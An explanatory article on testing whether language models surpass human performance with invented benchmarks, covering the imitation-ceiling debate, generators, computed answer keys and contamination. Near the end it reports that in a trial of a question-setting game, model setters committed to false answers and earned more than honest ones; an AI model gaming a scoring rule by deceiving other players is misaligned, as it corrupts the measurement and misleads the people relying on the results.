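# Testing whether language models exceed human performance with narrow synthetic benchmarks

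## What it means for a model to be superhuman at a task

A narrow synthetic benchmark is an invented task on which researchers compare a language model with people, such as translating sentences of a made-up language or finding the winning move in a new game. Because the designer makes up the rules, a program can work out the correct answer to every question, and no human expert has to supply it. Much of the interest in such tests comes from a dispute over whether a machine that learns from human writing can become better at anything than the people who produced that writing.

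A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over them in order. At every position, the model gives each possible next token a probability. The training software then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. The software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process through the whole collection. After training, the model can generate text from an opening by drawing new tokens from its predictions, one at a time.

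Developers call this stage pretraining, and most go further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists tool use, extra computation when answering, and reinforcement learning among the standard additions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a reward.

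A benchmark is a set of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. A model's score of 76 out of 100 can't be compared with human performance until people have answered the same questions. Their measured performance is the human baseline, and a report of it needs to describe who they were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in AI developers' model reports, calls for a summary figure for the human baseline, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and an account of any differences between the tests given to the people and to the model.

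### Five things the word can mean

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, but specifying the comparison removes much of the vagueness. A model is superhuman at a task when it scores above a stated human reference on a stated task under stated conditions. At least five references are in use: the average person, a trained expert, the best person, a group of people pooling their answers, and every source of the model's own training data.

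In a hypothetical example, a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, so guessing earns about 50. A small model that learned the task only from the recorded answers of five learners scores 76.

| Human reference | Score | Does the model beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average untrained adult | 58 | Yes |
| Average trained expert | 70 | Yes |
| Best person tested | 84 | No |
| Nine experts, deciding by majority vote | 90 | No |
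| Best of the five learners who supplied the training data | 66 | Yes |

The same table could support either the claim that this model is superhuman or the claim that it falls well short of human ability.

If nine experts each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right on about 90 percent of questions. Real experts tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the gain, but a majority vote can still beat the best individual.

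The comparison with the training sources can't be ranked by difficulty alongside the others, because its result also depends on how good the sources are. If the same model had learned from the records of the person who scored 84, its score of 76 would still beat the average expert but would now fall short of its source, even though the model's ability would be unchanged.

Published scales set very different bars. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a well-known scale by Morris and colleagues, on which "competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" means outperforming all humans. The invented model with its score of 76 would not qualify as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for "superintelligence", which requires a system to reliably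 outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, across virtually all domains. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and the human reference would otherwise keep moving. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a test with a hundred questions, where a person with a pencil is a different reference from a person without one.

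### The argument for a ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the supposed limit that human data sets on a model's performance. The argument for it starts from imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour by watching it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that such a program is by design not generally meant to outperform its expert. Pretraining resembles imitation on a huge scale. The training penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation exactly the probability with which a human author would have written it, so the best a model can do by that measure is to write as people write. If people get a kind of problem wrong a third of the time, a faithful model will get it wrong equally often.

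David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, grant that imitating people can produce competence across many tasks but doubt that it can produce superhuman ability by itself. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes their view that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". They propose letting systems learn from their own experience.

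Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind survey, proposes an "abstraction barrier". This is the hypothesis that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine concepts people have already put into words but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains only science from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity by reasoning. They may well be right, but that is a much larger feat than beating people at a defined task. They also allow that a system limited in this way might still be superhuman in speed and memory.

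### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which argues that predicting a text may take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer can produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them, which is easy. But the product comes first in the text, so a model has to factor 8633 to put a high probability on 89. No known method is practical when the primes are large enough, and Yudkowsky does not expect a model to manage it. He uses the example only to show that a predictor is not limited in principle to the writer's ability.

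Yudkowsky also gives more everyday examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what an experiment showed. The researchers did not have to predict the outcome to write it down. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes an example credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors keep case histories of a new disease they do not understand. The doctors record that patients who farm bats come in with a cough and then develop a fever. To predict the word "fever" reliably, a model would have to learn how the disease behaves, which is more than the doctors knew.

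These examples work because the text records something about the world that its writers could not have produced by thinking. The reply has a gap where a text records only the writers' own answers, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors he will make, and who makes the same errors when she plays him. Her performance does not measure her intelligence, but it is all an examiner sees. A model could know better than its sources and still score no higher than they do, because it keeps imitating them.

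Shortly before, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the ceiling argument to Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever answered that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the model might extrapolate to one. Patel asked where the insight would come from if the data held none. Sutskever said it would come from ordinary people's data, since predicting their words well means understanding the thoughts and circumstances behind them, and a model with that understanding could work out how someone with different characteristics would behave. He claimed this only "to a pretty decent degree" and offered no measurement.

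### What a hard training task does not prove

Yudkowsky also wrote that predicting internet text is harder than being an actual human. The main objection was that we can infer very little from a task's difficulty about what a learner will achieve at it. Predicting winning lottery numbers is hard, but nobody infers that the people who try have extraordinary minds. A model has limited computation, and training will direct it to where each unit lowers the penalty most. When a person makes the same mistake repeatedly, the most efficient way to predict it may be to copy the process that causes it, which is imitation. When the mistakes are random, trying to predict them mostly wastes computation. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reviewer accused him of switching between a bold claim, that the training task is harder than being human, and a safe one, that being human is not enough to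 solve the training task.

His defenders answered that he needed only the safe claim. The ceiling argument says that nothing in training pushes a model past human ability. The list of primes is a counterexample, because a model that could factor slightly better than people would receive a smaller penalty. The critic who pressed the point about lotteries accepted that conclusion and objected only to the step from task difficulty. Both sides therefore accept that the training goal sets no limit at human level. We cannot tell from the goal whether a given model, with its design and data, exceeds that level on a given task.

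Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that training on prediction shapes a model without determining how it works inside. He compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander is responding to people who dismiss models as mere predictors, but his argument applies equally to anyone who infers great ability from the same description. Even when a model predicts superbly, how it does so remains an open question. Asked how a news story will turn out, it might forecast the event directly, or it might do better by predicting the written reasoning of a person who thinks the story through. If the second route works better, much of the model's skill still depends on its picture of human thinking.

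### Two experiments

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people debated these essays, proposed testing the question. The writer sided with Yudkowsky and Sutskever but knew of no experiment on it, and thought that a narrow synthetic domain should make one fairly easy. The writer named next-token prediction as the only superhuman ability anyone had clearly shown in language models, and expected most people to dismiss it as a special case. Another candidate was continuing text in base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits that people can barely read. Knowing a great many facts would not impress people, because databases had done that by the early 1970s. The list is now dated, and Genewein and colleagues take it as given that current models are superhuman in many respects. But those models have been through reinforcement learning and much else besides pretraining, so their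 successes do little to settle the argument about imitation.

An invented domain has the advantage that its answers can be computed from rules instead of supplied by human labellers. On many ordinary benchmarks, the "correct" answers are human labels, and *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating those labels as the truth assumes that people are better than the model. A model therefore loses marks where it is right and the labellers were wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found enough faults in the evaluation of language understanding to conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman models, but that nobody could claim the opposite either without better tests.

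The proposal calls for two experiments that are easy to confuse. One gives an existing model and a group of people the same new task and compares their scores. This can show that the model beats average people, experts, the best person tested or a pooled group, but not that it is better than the people who wrote its training text. Nobody can list all those writers or measure how good they were, and none of them has a score on a newly invented task.

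In the other experiment, researchers train a new model only on the output of players, or of simulated experts, whose skill they have measured and deliberately kept low. They then check whether the model scores higher than every one of them. Experiments of this kind have found cases where it does, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sorts these cases into three types. A positive result is direct evidence against the ceiling argument, at least for that task and that kind of data. The model can pass without playing impressively. The one in the table passes with a score of 76 because the learners it was trained on never scored above 66, but the best person tested would still beat it comfortably.

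## Building an invented task with a known best score

Researchers need a task they can score without trusting human answers, whether they test an existing model or train a new one on weak players. An invented task can meet this need and also have a known ceiling, which is the best score any player, human or machine, could reach with the information given. Without a known ceiling, a score of 70 percent could mean that a model has mastered the task or that it has missed much of what there was to learn.

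### From an ability to a generator

The designer starts with an ability narrow enough to define with rules, such as working out who is related to whom from a set of short biographies. "Reasoning" would be too broad. The rules specify what the player sees, what a question looks like and what counts as a correct answer. A program called a generator then uses the rules to produce test questions. A number called a random seed determines all the generator's random choices, so the designer can reuse a seed to reproduce a test or change it to create a new one.

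*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates the biography task. The program grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, and it makes some pairs of people friends at random. It gives everyone a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies, then writes a short article about each person from fixed sentence patterns. It builds questions from a grammar in which a phrase such as "the friend of" can precede a name or another such phrase, so a question about David's friend can be extended to one about David's brother's friend's nephew. Generating a population of 100,000, with its articles and questions, takes about six minutes on eight processor cores.

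Fixed sentence patterns make dull reading, and Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles instead. They found factual errors in the results and went back to the patterns. Such errors can make an article contradict the answer key, so that a player reads that David is a baker when the key lists him as a farmer.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) accepted some of that risk in *SynthWorlds* to get more natural text. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the people, places and institutions new names of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model then wrote more than 6,000 linked documents from 161,000 facts. A parallel set has the same sentences with the real names. The questions require a player to combine facts from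 several documents or to get from one document to another by following links.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) is the broadest of these projects, a library of more than 100 generators for subjects including algebra, geometry, logic and games. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues wrote it mainly for training models, and public generators are now a common source of training data, as in *Reasoning Core* (2026).

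### Computing the answer key

The answer key should come from the same rules as the questions. PhantomWiki stores its invented world in Prolog, a logic programming language, as a list of facts and a few definitions. For example, Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling whose son is Y. The grammar produces each question in English along with the matching Prolog query. Prolog then returns every person who fits, while the player has to find them using only the articles.

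When a puzzle has too many correct solutions to list, a checking program can replace the answer key. For example, it is easy to write a program that tests whether a completed sudoku grid obeys the rules, and the program does not need to be able to solve the puzzle. Stojanovski and colleagues require every task in their library to be checkable automatically, without human judgement.

Using human labels as the answer key can reverse a ranking, because a model loses marks when it is right and the labellers are wrong. Suppose labellers answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right. If their answers become the key, a perfect model scores 90, while a model that copies all their answers, including the mistakes, scores 100.

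Questions written and solved by experts are safer than that, but they also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, released a corrected version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

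One would expect that pattern if the faulty problems were lowering every model's score. A faulty problem lowers the scores of the strongest participants most, since a weak one would probably have missed it anyway. The ranking of models can still be correct, but the faulty problems invalidate any claim about how close the best model is to a perfect score, and any comparison with people whose mistakes happen to match the answer key.

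A computed answer key can also be wrong, because programs have bugs. To catch them, a designer can write a second program that solves the same questions by a different method, such as trying every possibility on small cases, and compare the answers. Fixing a bug then corrects the key for every question the generator produces, whereas Epoch AI had to deal with its faulty problems individually.

### A source that prints A or B

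The simplest useful example is a source that prints one letter at a time. Each letter is A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, regardless of what came before. The player sees the letters so far and guesses the next one.

A player who always guesses A is right 70 percent of the time. Nobody can do better in the long run, because the earlier letters carry no information about the next one beyond the fact that A is more common. Guessing by coin toss scores 50 percent. A player who guesses A on 70 percent of turns and B on the rest scores 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Psychologists call this strategy probability matching, and they call always guessing A maximising.

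These numbers are easier to compare after rescaling:

(score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Chance is 0.50 here and the ceiling is 0.70. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the maximiser scores 1, the coin tosser scores 0, and the probability matcher scores (0.58 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.4. The matcher's raw accuracy is only 12 percentage points below the ceiling, but that is only two fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

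The designer could instead ask for a probability and charge the penalty that developers use in pretraining, −log *p* for the letter that actually appears. The average penalty is called the log loss. It is lowest for a player who always gives A a probability of exactly 0.7:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits

No player can expect a log loss below 0.881 bits, because the remaining uncertainty is in the source. Someone who always gives A a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit. Someone who always gives it 0.99 has a log loss of about 2 bits, even though guessing A every time would reach the ceiling on accuracy. Guessing well requires knowing only which letter is more common, while a good log loss also requires knowing by how much.

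A player who has not been told the probability of A has to estimate it, so the ceiling is lower at the start of the sequence. Laplace's rule estimates it by adding one to the count of each letter. After 7 A's in 10 letters, the estimate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67. This is the best estimate for a player who began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected log loss on the next letter is then 0.885 bits, only slightly more than the 0.881 bits for a player who knows the probability. But other ten-letter sequences can be misleading. Averaged over all the sequences the source might print, a player who guesses whichever letter has been more common so far will be right about 66 percent of the time on the eleventh letter, so 70 percent is too high a standard at that point.

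### People often guess in proportion

Psychologists have studied tasks like this one since the 1950s and found that adults often don't maximise. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid people for correct predictions over 240 rounds. Each round offered two or three shapes, and in some versions one shape was correct 70 percent of the time. In the first 60 rounds, people chose that shape about 70 percent of the time. By midway they chose it significantly more often than that, and the improvement was greater with three shapes than with two. Guinea baboons, playing for food on closely matched tasks, tended to maximise.

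One explanation is that people look for patterns in random sequences. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, gave 84 young adults a task with the same 0.7 probability and fitted a learning model to their choices. They estimated that 85 percent of participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6 percent, compared with 19 percent for trying out the less rewarding option and 13 percent for giving too much weight to recent outcomes.

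Telling people the odds does not necessarily stop them from matching their guesses to those odds. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes an experiment by Koehler and James in which participants knew that an urn held 30 green marbles and 10 red ones. Matching was still the most common strategy, although it is right only 62.5 percent of the time and always guessing green is right 75 percent of the time. In another experiment, *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants predicted 42 percent of stimuli correctly when they could have reached 60 percent by always naming the most frequent one. Payment schemes made little difference in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), where average behaviour fell between matching and the best strategy. However, Saldana and colleagues cite other work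 by Koehler and James in which people became more likely to use the best strategy once someone had pointed it out.

A model that always guesses A would therefore beat many of these people, and the result would meet the definition of superhuman performance at that task. But it would be poor evidence that the model is better than people at learning frequencies, because a person who divides their guesses 70 to 30 has learned the frequencies very well and is using them badly. If the people and the model both had to state a probability, the designer could measure what they had learned separately from how they chose.

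The same problem can make a model look worse than it is. A language model might give A a probability of exactly 0.7 and have the lowest possible log loss. But if the software samples the answer from the model's probabilities, the model will score 58 percent. A player who always repeats the last letter also scores 58 percent, because the chance that two letters in a row agree is again 0.7² + 0.3². Some models lean towards that behaviour. In the repeated-choice tasks of *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models' choices matched those of a simulated player that relied on recent outcomes 78 to 91 percent of the time on average. This was a much stronger recency bias than people showed.

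### Adding a hidden state

The A/B source is too easy to be a serious test, since a player can reach the ceiling by noticing which letter is more common. The task becomes much richer if the source is a hidden Markov model, which has states that the player can't see. The current state determines how likely each letter is, and the state changes at random from step to step.

Suppose the source has a high state, in which it prints A with probability 0.9, and a low state, in which it prints A with probability 0.1. After each letter, it moves from high to low with probability 0.05 and from low to high with probability 0.15. The source spends three quarters of its time in the high state and still prints A 70 percent of the time overall, but the earlier letters now carry information about its current state.

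The forward algorithm computes the best prediction. It keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every letter:

1. Before any letter appears, the high state has probability 0.75 and the low state 0.25.
2. The source prints B. The algorithm multiplies each state's probability by the chance of a B in that state, which gives 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for high and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for low. Dividing by their sum turns these into 0.25 and 0.75.
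3. The state may now change, so the probability that the next letter comes from the high state is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.35.
4. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38.

The best guess after this single B is therefore another B. After a long run of A's, one B is more likely to be an exception, and the same calculation gives A a probability of about 0.64. The table compares simple strategies on the two sources.

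| Strategy | Accuracy, original source | Accuracy, source with hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Guess A 70 percent of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Always guess A | 70% | 70% |
| Repeat the last letter | 58% | 77% |
| Best possible prediction | 70% | just under 80% |

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available Qwen and Llama models on sequences of this kind without training them on the task. Each prompt contained part of a sequence, and the model had to predict the next symbol. The study covered 234 settings with up to 64 hidden states and 64 symbols, and averaged each setting's results over 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols.

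In many settings, the models' accuracy approached that of a reference predictor that knew the true probabilities of the source. The probabilities the models gave to the possible symbols also moved towards the correct ones, so the models learned more than which symbol was most likely. They consistently did better than standard statistical methods that had to learn from the same sequence. The models converged reliably when the source was fairly predictable and when it mixed fast, meaning that information about its current state soon stops being useful. With slow mixing, they needed much longer sequences. The reference predictor was also less accurate in the settings where the models did poorly, so part of the difficulty lay in the task itself.

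The 2025 paper describes its reference as the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path through the hidden states. But the best prediction of the next symbol adds up the probabilities of all possible paths, as the forward algorithm does. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, uses the forward algorithm as its reference. In tests of 12 models across 75 settings, predictions again generally approached the best possible ones as the sequence grew longer, with some exceptions.

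These studies compared models with algorithms rather than people, but the best possible score is the same for everyone. Where a model has nearly reached it, no person could score much higher, though a careful person with a calculator might do just as well. It would take an experiment to find out whether ordinary people would come close.

The 2025 study also shows that a designer who replaces an invented task with real data no longer knows the best possible score. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, the models predicted the left-or-right choices of laboratory mice with 86.2 percent accuracy, against 82.2 percent for a model that neuroscientists had built for the purpose. Nobody knows how much higher accuracy could go, because nobody knows the probabilities behind the mice's choices. The remaining 13.8 percent could be pure noise or a pattern that both the language models and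 the neuroscientists' model missed.

### Setting the difficulty

A generator needs controls that make questions harder without changing the ability they test. PhantomWiki has one for the number of reasoning steps and another for the size of the population. Its articles mention only immediate relatives, so finding someone's nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. A larger population means more articles to search. SynthWorlds varies the number of facts a question combines. For its navigation task, it sets difficulty by the average number of clicks a player choosing links at random would need, which ranges from 50 to 10 million.

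Stojanovski and colleagues separate controls of this kind from stylistic ones, such as variable names or number format, which are supposed to leave difficulty unchanged. Stylistic controls are useful for checking a test. If scores fall when only the variable names change, the questions are measuring something besides the rules.

Designers can't assume that a control changes difficulty as intended. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of hidden states made no difference to how quickly models converged when the unpredictability of the source was held constant. Gong and colleagues checked their own control and found that questions with more steps were harder for every model they tried. Increasing the population from 50 to 500 reduced GPT-4o's score from about 51 to 41 out of 100 when its prompt contained all the articles and some worked examples. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer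 ones may do much better at the same settings.

Stojanovski and colleagues reported much steeper falls. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 72 percentage points on coding tasks and 34 on graph problems between the easy and hard settings. They take this as a sign that models at that time had only shallow competence. The drops are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because small errors can add up to a steep fall. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step problem only 36 percent of the time. People also make mistakes in long calculations, so we would need to know how quickly their scores fall before concluding that models are different.

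### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. In the example with hidden states, repeating the last letter scores 77 percent when the ceiling is just under 80. A model could therefore achieve more than nine tenths of the available improvement over chance without tracking the hidden state. If the designer uses this shortcut's score in place of chance in the rescaling formula, fewer than three percentage points remain for showing further skill. The designer can fix this by changing the source, for instance by making individual letters less informative and the states longer-lasting.

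A nearly perfect score on the hidden Markov task doesn't show that a model tracks hidden states as the forward algorithm does. In the 2025 study, a predictor that knew the true probabilities but looked only at the most recent symbol came close to the reference when mixing was fast, which was also one of the conditions under which language models converged most reliably. The models did beat simple methods that count which symbol tends to follow which, so they were using more than the crudest shortcut. The 2026 study compared the models' predictions with several known methods and found that none matched across all settings. A very small model trained on a single source for that study relied mainly on a short window of recent symbols.

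The practical way to find shortcuts is to write programs that use them and see how well they score. One program might always give the most common answer, another might copy the last item, and another might answer without reading the part of the material that should matter. Gu and colleagues did the equivalent with language models by asking the SynthWorlds questions without supplying the documents. On the version with real names, the models scored about 20 out of 100 from what they already knew. With invented names they scored almost zero, so the new names had removed this shortcut and the questions did not reveal the answers. When given the relevant documents, the models did as well with the invented names as with the real ones, or better, so the new names had not made the reading harder.

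The navigation task leaked more information. A model that saw only the links on each page, without the text, still had modest success on the easiest pairs, because even an invented name can reveal that something is a university or a city. A small leak like this need not ruin a test, as long as the designer measures it and counts only what a player achieves beyond it.

### Leaving room above human scores

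A test can't show superhuman performance if good human players already reach its ceiling, even when that ceiling is well below 100 percent. The A/B source has this problem. Its best possible score is 70 percent on average, and anyone can reach that by always guessing A. The room for superhuman performance is the gap between the best human score and the ceiling, which here is zero, so a model that scores 74 in a short test has been lucky.

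The opposite mistake is to make the task so hard that everyone performs at chance. The designer will usually need a range of difficulties, from questions most people can answer to questions the best people often miss. If the best person tested gets a rescaled score of 0.6, a better player could lead by as much as 0.4. If the best person gets 0.97, even a perfect player could lead by only 0.03, and distinguishing that lead from luck would take a very large number of questions.

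Small pilot studies help find this range and catch ordinary mistakes. People may misread an instruction and score badly for reasons unrelated to the ability. Models may give the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. Running the program that computes the key through the whole test as a player can also reveal errors. If it does not reach the ceiling, either the scoring or the calculation is wrong. Limits on the number of moves need a similar check. Gu and colleagues allowed 30 steps in their navigation task, and no target needed more than 11, so a perfect player could reach every target. After the pilot, a new seed gives fresh questions for the real test.

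Designers need to pilot the task with both people and models because a difficulty control may not affect them equally. Doubling the number of articles might add a lot of work for a person but very little for a model that can hold them all in its prompt. A designer who adjusts the difficulty using only models could easily produce a test that people struggle with because it strains their patience or memory. The model would then win, but perhaps not because it is better at the ability the designer meant to test.

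### When no one can compute a key

For some abilities, such as judging a novel's quality or a plan's wisdom, there are no rules from which a program could calculate the correct answers. If several people have labelled the same items, statistical methods can sometimes still bound a model's accuracy from how often the labellers agree. Competitive games need no answer key, because the difficulty comes from the opponents and the rules determine who won.

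A recent proposal extends that idea to questions by having the players set them for one another. In each round, one player writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. The others assign a probability to each answer. They score higher when they give the committed answer more probability, and the setter scores higher when their probabilities differ widely. A question that everyone finds easy produces no spread. A question that depends on a secret, such as a number the setter is thinking of, should produce none either, because a sensible player will answer 50 percent. To score well, the setter has to find questions that separate stronger players from weaker ones, and these questions can get harder as the players improve.

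A setter can exploit the game by committing to a false answer. In a first trial with language models, such questions earned their setters more than honest ones did, apparently because some players answered truthfully while others anticipated the trick. The game then rewards guessing the setter's intentions as well as knowing the answer. The game also only ranks its participants, so even if a model came first among people and other models, we would not know how much better it was possible to do.

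## Ruling out memorised answers

An answer key shows whether answers are right, but not how the test-taker reached them. A person can translate a sentence into Welsh by working out the grammar from examples on the page, or by already speaking Welsh. Language models have read so much that they often already know the language, while the people taking the same test don't. A higher score for the model is then poor evidence that it reasons better.

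Suppose a linguistics puzzle contains a dozen Welsh sentences with English translations, and the task is to translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Training could have helped a model solve this puzzle in four ways, and generating a new puzzle rules out only some of them.

| Kind of exposure | What the training data contained | Does a freshly generated item remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | This puzzle and its solution | Yes, if the generator can make enough different items |
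| Template | The same puzzle with other nouns and verbs | Only if the patterns behind the item are new too |
| Task family | Other linguistics puzzles | No |
| World knowledge | Ordinary Welsh text | Only if the language is invented |

Contamination is exposure to the test item, its answer or a close copy. Exposure to other items in the same task family counts as practice, which can make a model better at such puzzles without revealing the answer to this one. Exposure to an item built from the same template is contamination if only a character's name changes, because the old answer still works, but practice if the numbers in a sum change, because the model has to calculate again.

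A new seed doesn't guarantee a new item. There are only 8,100 ways to choose two two-digit numbers to add, so a generator of two-digit sums will keep producing questions that are already online. A designer should count the possible items, or compare each new one with those already published.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

The most direct control is to generate the test after the model's training data ends. A model whose data stops in March cannot have read a puzzle that a program produced in June. But a developer's announced cutoff may apply only to pretraining, with newer material used in later stages, and a model that can search the web during the test has no effective cutoff. Even a new puzzle may be easier for a model that has seen its template, practised on similar puzzles or can draw on world knowledge.

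Keeping the seed secret protects the items in a similar way, but if the generator is public, anyone can use it to make a million similar questions. Keeping the generator secret too protects the templates, but then outside researchers can't check the answer key or look for shortcuts. The designer can get around this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the generator before the test and the generator itself afterwards. The hash is a short code that won't match if anyone edited the generator in between.

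It is also hard to keep questions secret when they are used repeatedly. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and the test's designer then has to trust the developer not to train on them. It is safer to use each set of questions only once.

Designers who publish a test can put a canary string in every file. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and delete the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. But the string only keeps a test out of training data if developers filter for it, and people who copy a question into a blog post or forum usually leave it out, so a model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the questions.

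### Finding traces of memorised data

Researchers can also look for signs that a model has already seen a published test. One method uses the order of the questions. Suppose a file lists 100 questions in an arbitrary order. The researchers calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole file in that order and in 999 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable, so that result would be strong evidence that the model has seen it.

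This test is useful only in limited cases. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It can give a false alarm if the designer sorted the questions in some natural way, such as from easy to hard. It will also miss a model that was trained on the questions separately. Other methods compare the probability of a question's exact wording with that of paraphrases, but a model may assign the original a higher probability because it is better written. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, judge that existing methods for detecting what a model was trained on have had partial success at best.

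Getting a model to recite the answers is more convincing evidence that it memorised them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from 12 public software projects, and for some time it was a standard measure of how well models write code. Each problem is based on a fault that people had already fixed, so both the fault and the solution were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit that tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised problems.

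OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question each of the three models over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 was given the description, the reference fix and the tests, so it might have revealed the answer. A judging model therefore checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini produced both for one problem when given little more than its identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

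The audit also shows how this knowledge can raise a score. In one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that this setting was added around that time. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and judged that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description, including other unstated requirements. Faulty problems and contamination make each other worse, because a model that has seen the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

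OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit proves that models were exposed to certain tasks, but it does not establish how many points they gained, and they may have solved other tasks without help. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder cases of exposure there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

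### Changing the names

Replacing real names with invented ones can remove the advantage a model gets from world knowledge, as it did in SynthWorlds. But it can also make questions harder to read, especially for models.

*Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) describes logic questions in which random letters replaced the names of relationships, so that "yufevh" might mean "is a friend of". An early ChatGPT did better with short labels such as "r1" than with random letters, probably because the tokenizer split the random words into single letters, which the model struggled to treat as one word.

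Newer models seem to cope better with disguised terms. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and tested whether they could work out how the state of play would develop over several steps. Disguising the terms in the rules lowered the scores only mildly. Random strings lowered them least, and ordinary dictionary words with the wrong meanings lowered them most. This is probably because a model has to override the usual meaning of "bishop" if the word now means an empty square, while "qzvt" has no usual meaning. A designer can try several naming schemes in the pilot and drop any that make the task harder by themselves.

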